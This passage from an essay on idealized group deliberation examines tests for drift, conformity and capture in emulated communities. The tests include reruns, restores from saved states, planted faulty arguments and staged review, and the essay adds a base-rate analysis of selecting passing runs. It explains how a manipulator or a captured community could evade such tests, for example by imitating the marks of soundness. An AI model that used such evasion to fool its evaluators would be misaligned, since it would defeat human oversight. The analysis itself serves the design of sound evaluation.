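The researchers could rerun the deliberation from the beginning with a trivial change, such as who sits together at the first meal. If some runs end up for family loyalty and others against it, chance or the order of events probably decided the outcome. One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* expects slight variants of a reflection process to disagree vehemently, because everything people learn affects how they understand what they learn next. The researchers could also find the day two runs first diverged and see whether anyone had given a reason. Reruns are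 a good test for drift, but they miss capture and shared prejudice, which can produce the same answer every time, as the experiments with copies of language models showed.

Restarting from a saved state is better for detecting conformity. Researchers could copy the community as it was in year three and hold a secret ballot in the copy, so the original group never learns about it. To look for capture, they could remove the leader from one copy and supply the missing books to another. But every copy would contain whatever went wrong before the first saved state, such as a bad brain recording or a biased choice of members.

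Restarts can also expose some very subtle manipulation. Christiano describes an attacker who thinks of several natural remarks and always uses the one that most favours their preferred conclusion. If each remark is equally likely to favour either side and the attacker has four to choose from, about 94% of the remarks people hear will favour the attacker's side, since all four favour the other side only one time in sixteen. A listener can't easily tell this from an honest discussion in which one side has better arguments.

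If the attacker runs the simulation and replays each conversation until a member says something useful to their side, fresh restarts will expose this because only about half of the new remarks will favour that side. But if the attacker is a member who silently chooses which remarks to make, 94% will still favour their side after a restart, so researchers won't be able to detect the manipulation this way.

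Earlier versions of the group could also judge later ones, which would apply Demski's idea of endorsement to a group's own future. The group of year 90 might approve of the views it will hold in year 100, the group of year 80 might approve of those of year 90, and so on back to the start. But a patient manipulator could make every step small enough to win approval, so the researchers should also show the final view to the first group. Its rejection would not be conclusive, because it lacks a century of experience.

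Researchers could test whether a copied community's reasoning has degenerated by slipping fifty faulty arguments into its library and counting how many the members catch. If they catch 40 in year 1 but a copy from year 80 catches only 15 of a similar set, the group has become worse at criticism. It also matters which errors they miss. If half of the arguments support the group's view and half oppose it, and members catch 22 of the 25 opposing arguments but only 6 of the 25 supporting ones, they are probably sparing the view from criticism because of conformity or capture. The test can't detect a mistake that the researchers share, or a group that reasons perfectly from a false premise its leader supplied.

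Researchers can test whether the group can still reason about the world by asking it questions with known answers. The best questions concern things discovered after the brain recordings, such as a new theorem or who committed a crime, so that no member can remember the answer. A group that has degenerated should do badly. A captured group may do well, because its leader may have no reason to mislead it about theorems. Moral questions would be more relevant, but researchers could only grade the answers against what they already believe, which would make this a content test.

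Finally, researchers could give reviewers access in stages, because anyone who reads the whole record may fall for the same arguments as the members. A few reviewers would read a small part and report to colleagues who had read none of it. As a control, the group's best speakers could also argue for a conclusion the group rejects. If they convert just as many reviewers to it, their skill explains the conversions better than the merits of the group's view do. This control follows Carlsmith's suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked for any message. It would detect capture by a gifted speaker but miss a harmful idea that persuades people only because of its particular content. Reviewers might also reject a sound view that people can appreciate only by living with it.

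All these tests give power to whoever runs them, since that person can leave out inconvenient results. Separate teams with their own copies of the saved states could reduce this risk. The emulated people may also know that researchers can test them, and so treat every strange argument as planted.

Emulating people also raises a moral concern. *Computation Hazards*, a summary of discussions about the dangers of large computations, warns that accurately simulated people might be conscious and suffer. One run of sixty people for a hundred years contains 6,000 years of human life, and a thousand runs contain six million.

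### When most runs are captured

Running the deliberation many times and keeping a run that passes the tests can still select a captured run, even if the tests are very good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are sound and 990 are captured. A sound run passes a test 90% of the time, and a captured run passes 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90, far higher than for any mark an outsider could find on the island. Yet about 9 sound runs and 10 captured ones will pass, so a passing run is about as likely to be captured as sound.

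The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | Sound runs that pass | Captured runs that pass | Chance that a passing run is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Captured runs imitate the marks, and half of them pass | 9 | 495 | 2% |
| A second, independent test of the same quality | 8.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| A second test that half of the captured runs passing the first also pass | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
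| One test, but 100 of the 1,000 runs are sound | 90 | 9 | 91% |

Imitation, where a captured community looks sound, does the most damage, and it can happen without anyone in the emulation knowing about the test. If developers keep adjusting the setup until more runs pass, they may be selecting for such communities. A second test helps a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first.

Choosing the run with the highest score is also risky. Suppose scores vary equally within each kind of run, and sound runs score one standard deviation higher on average. The best of the 10 sound runs will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the captured average, but the best of the 990 captured runs will typically score about 3.2 above it, because there are so many more of them. The highest-scoring run will therefore usually be a captured one.

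Making capture rarer is safer than relying on a stricter test. Increasing the number of sound runs from 10 to 100 raises the chance that a passing run is sound to 91%. Cutting the captured runs' pass rate from 1% to 0.1% would do almost as much, but that gain disappears if the members of captured runs learn to imitate the marks. Developers could make capture rarer by varying the members, preventing anyone from controlling what the others read, and warning everyone at the start about known failures.

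The researchers could also compare the conclusions of the runs that pass. If nine of the nineteen agree and the other ten each reach a different view, the nine are probably the sound ones. But if one person chose the books for every run, as Ruth might have done for the eight farms, the ten captured runs may all agree, and they will outnumber the sound ones.
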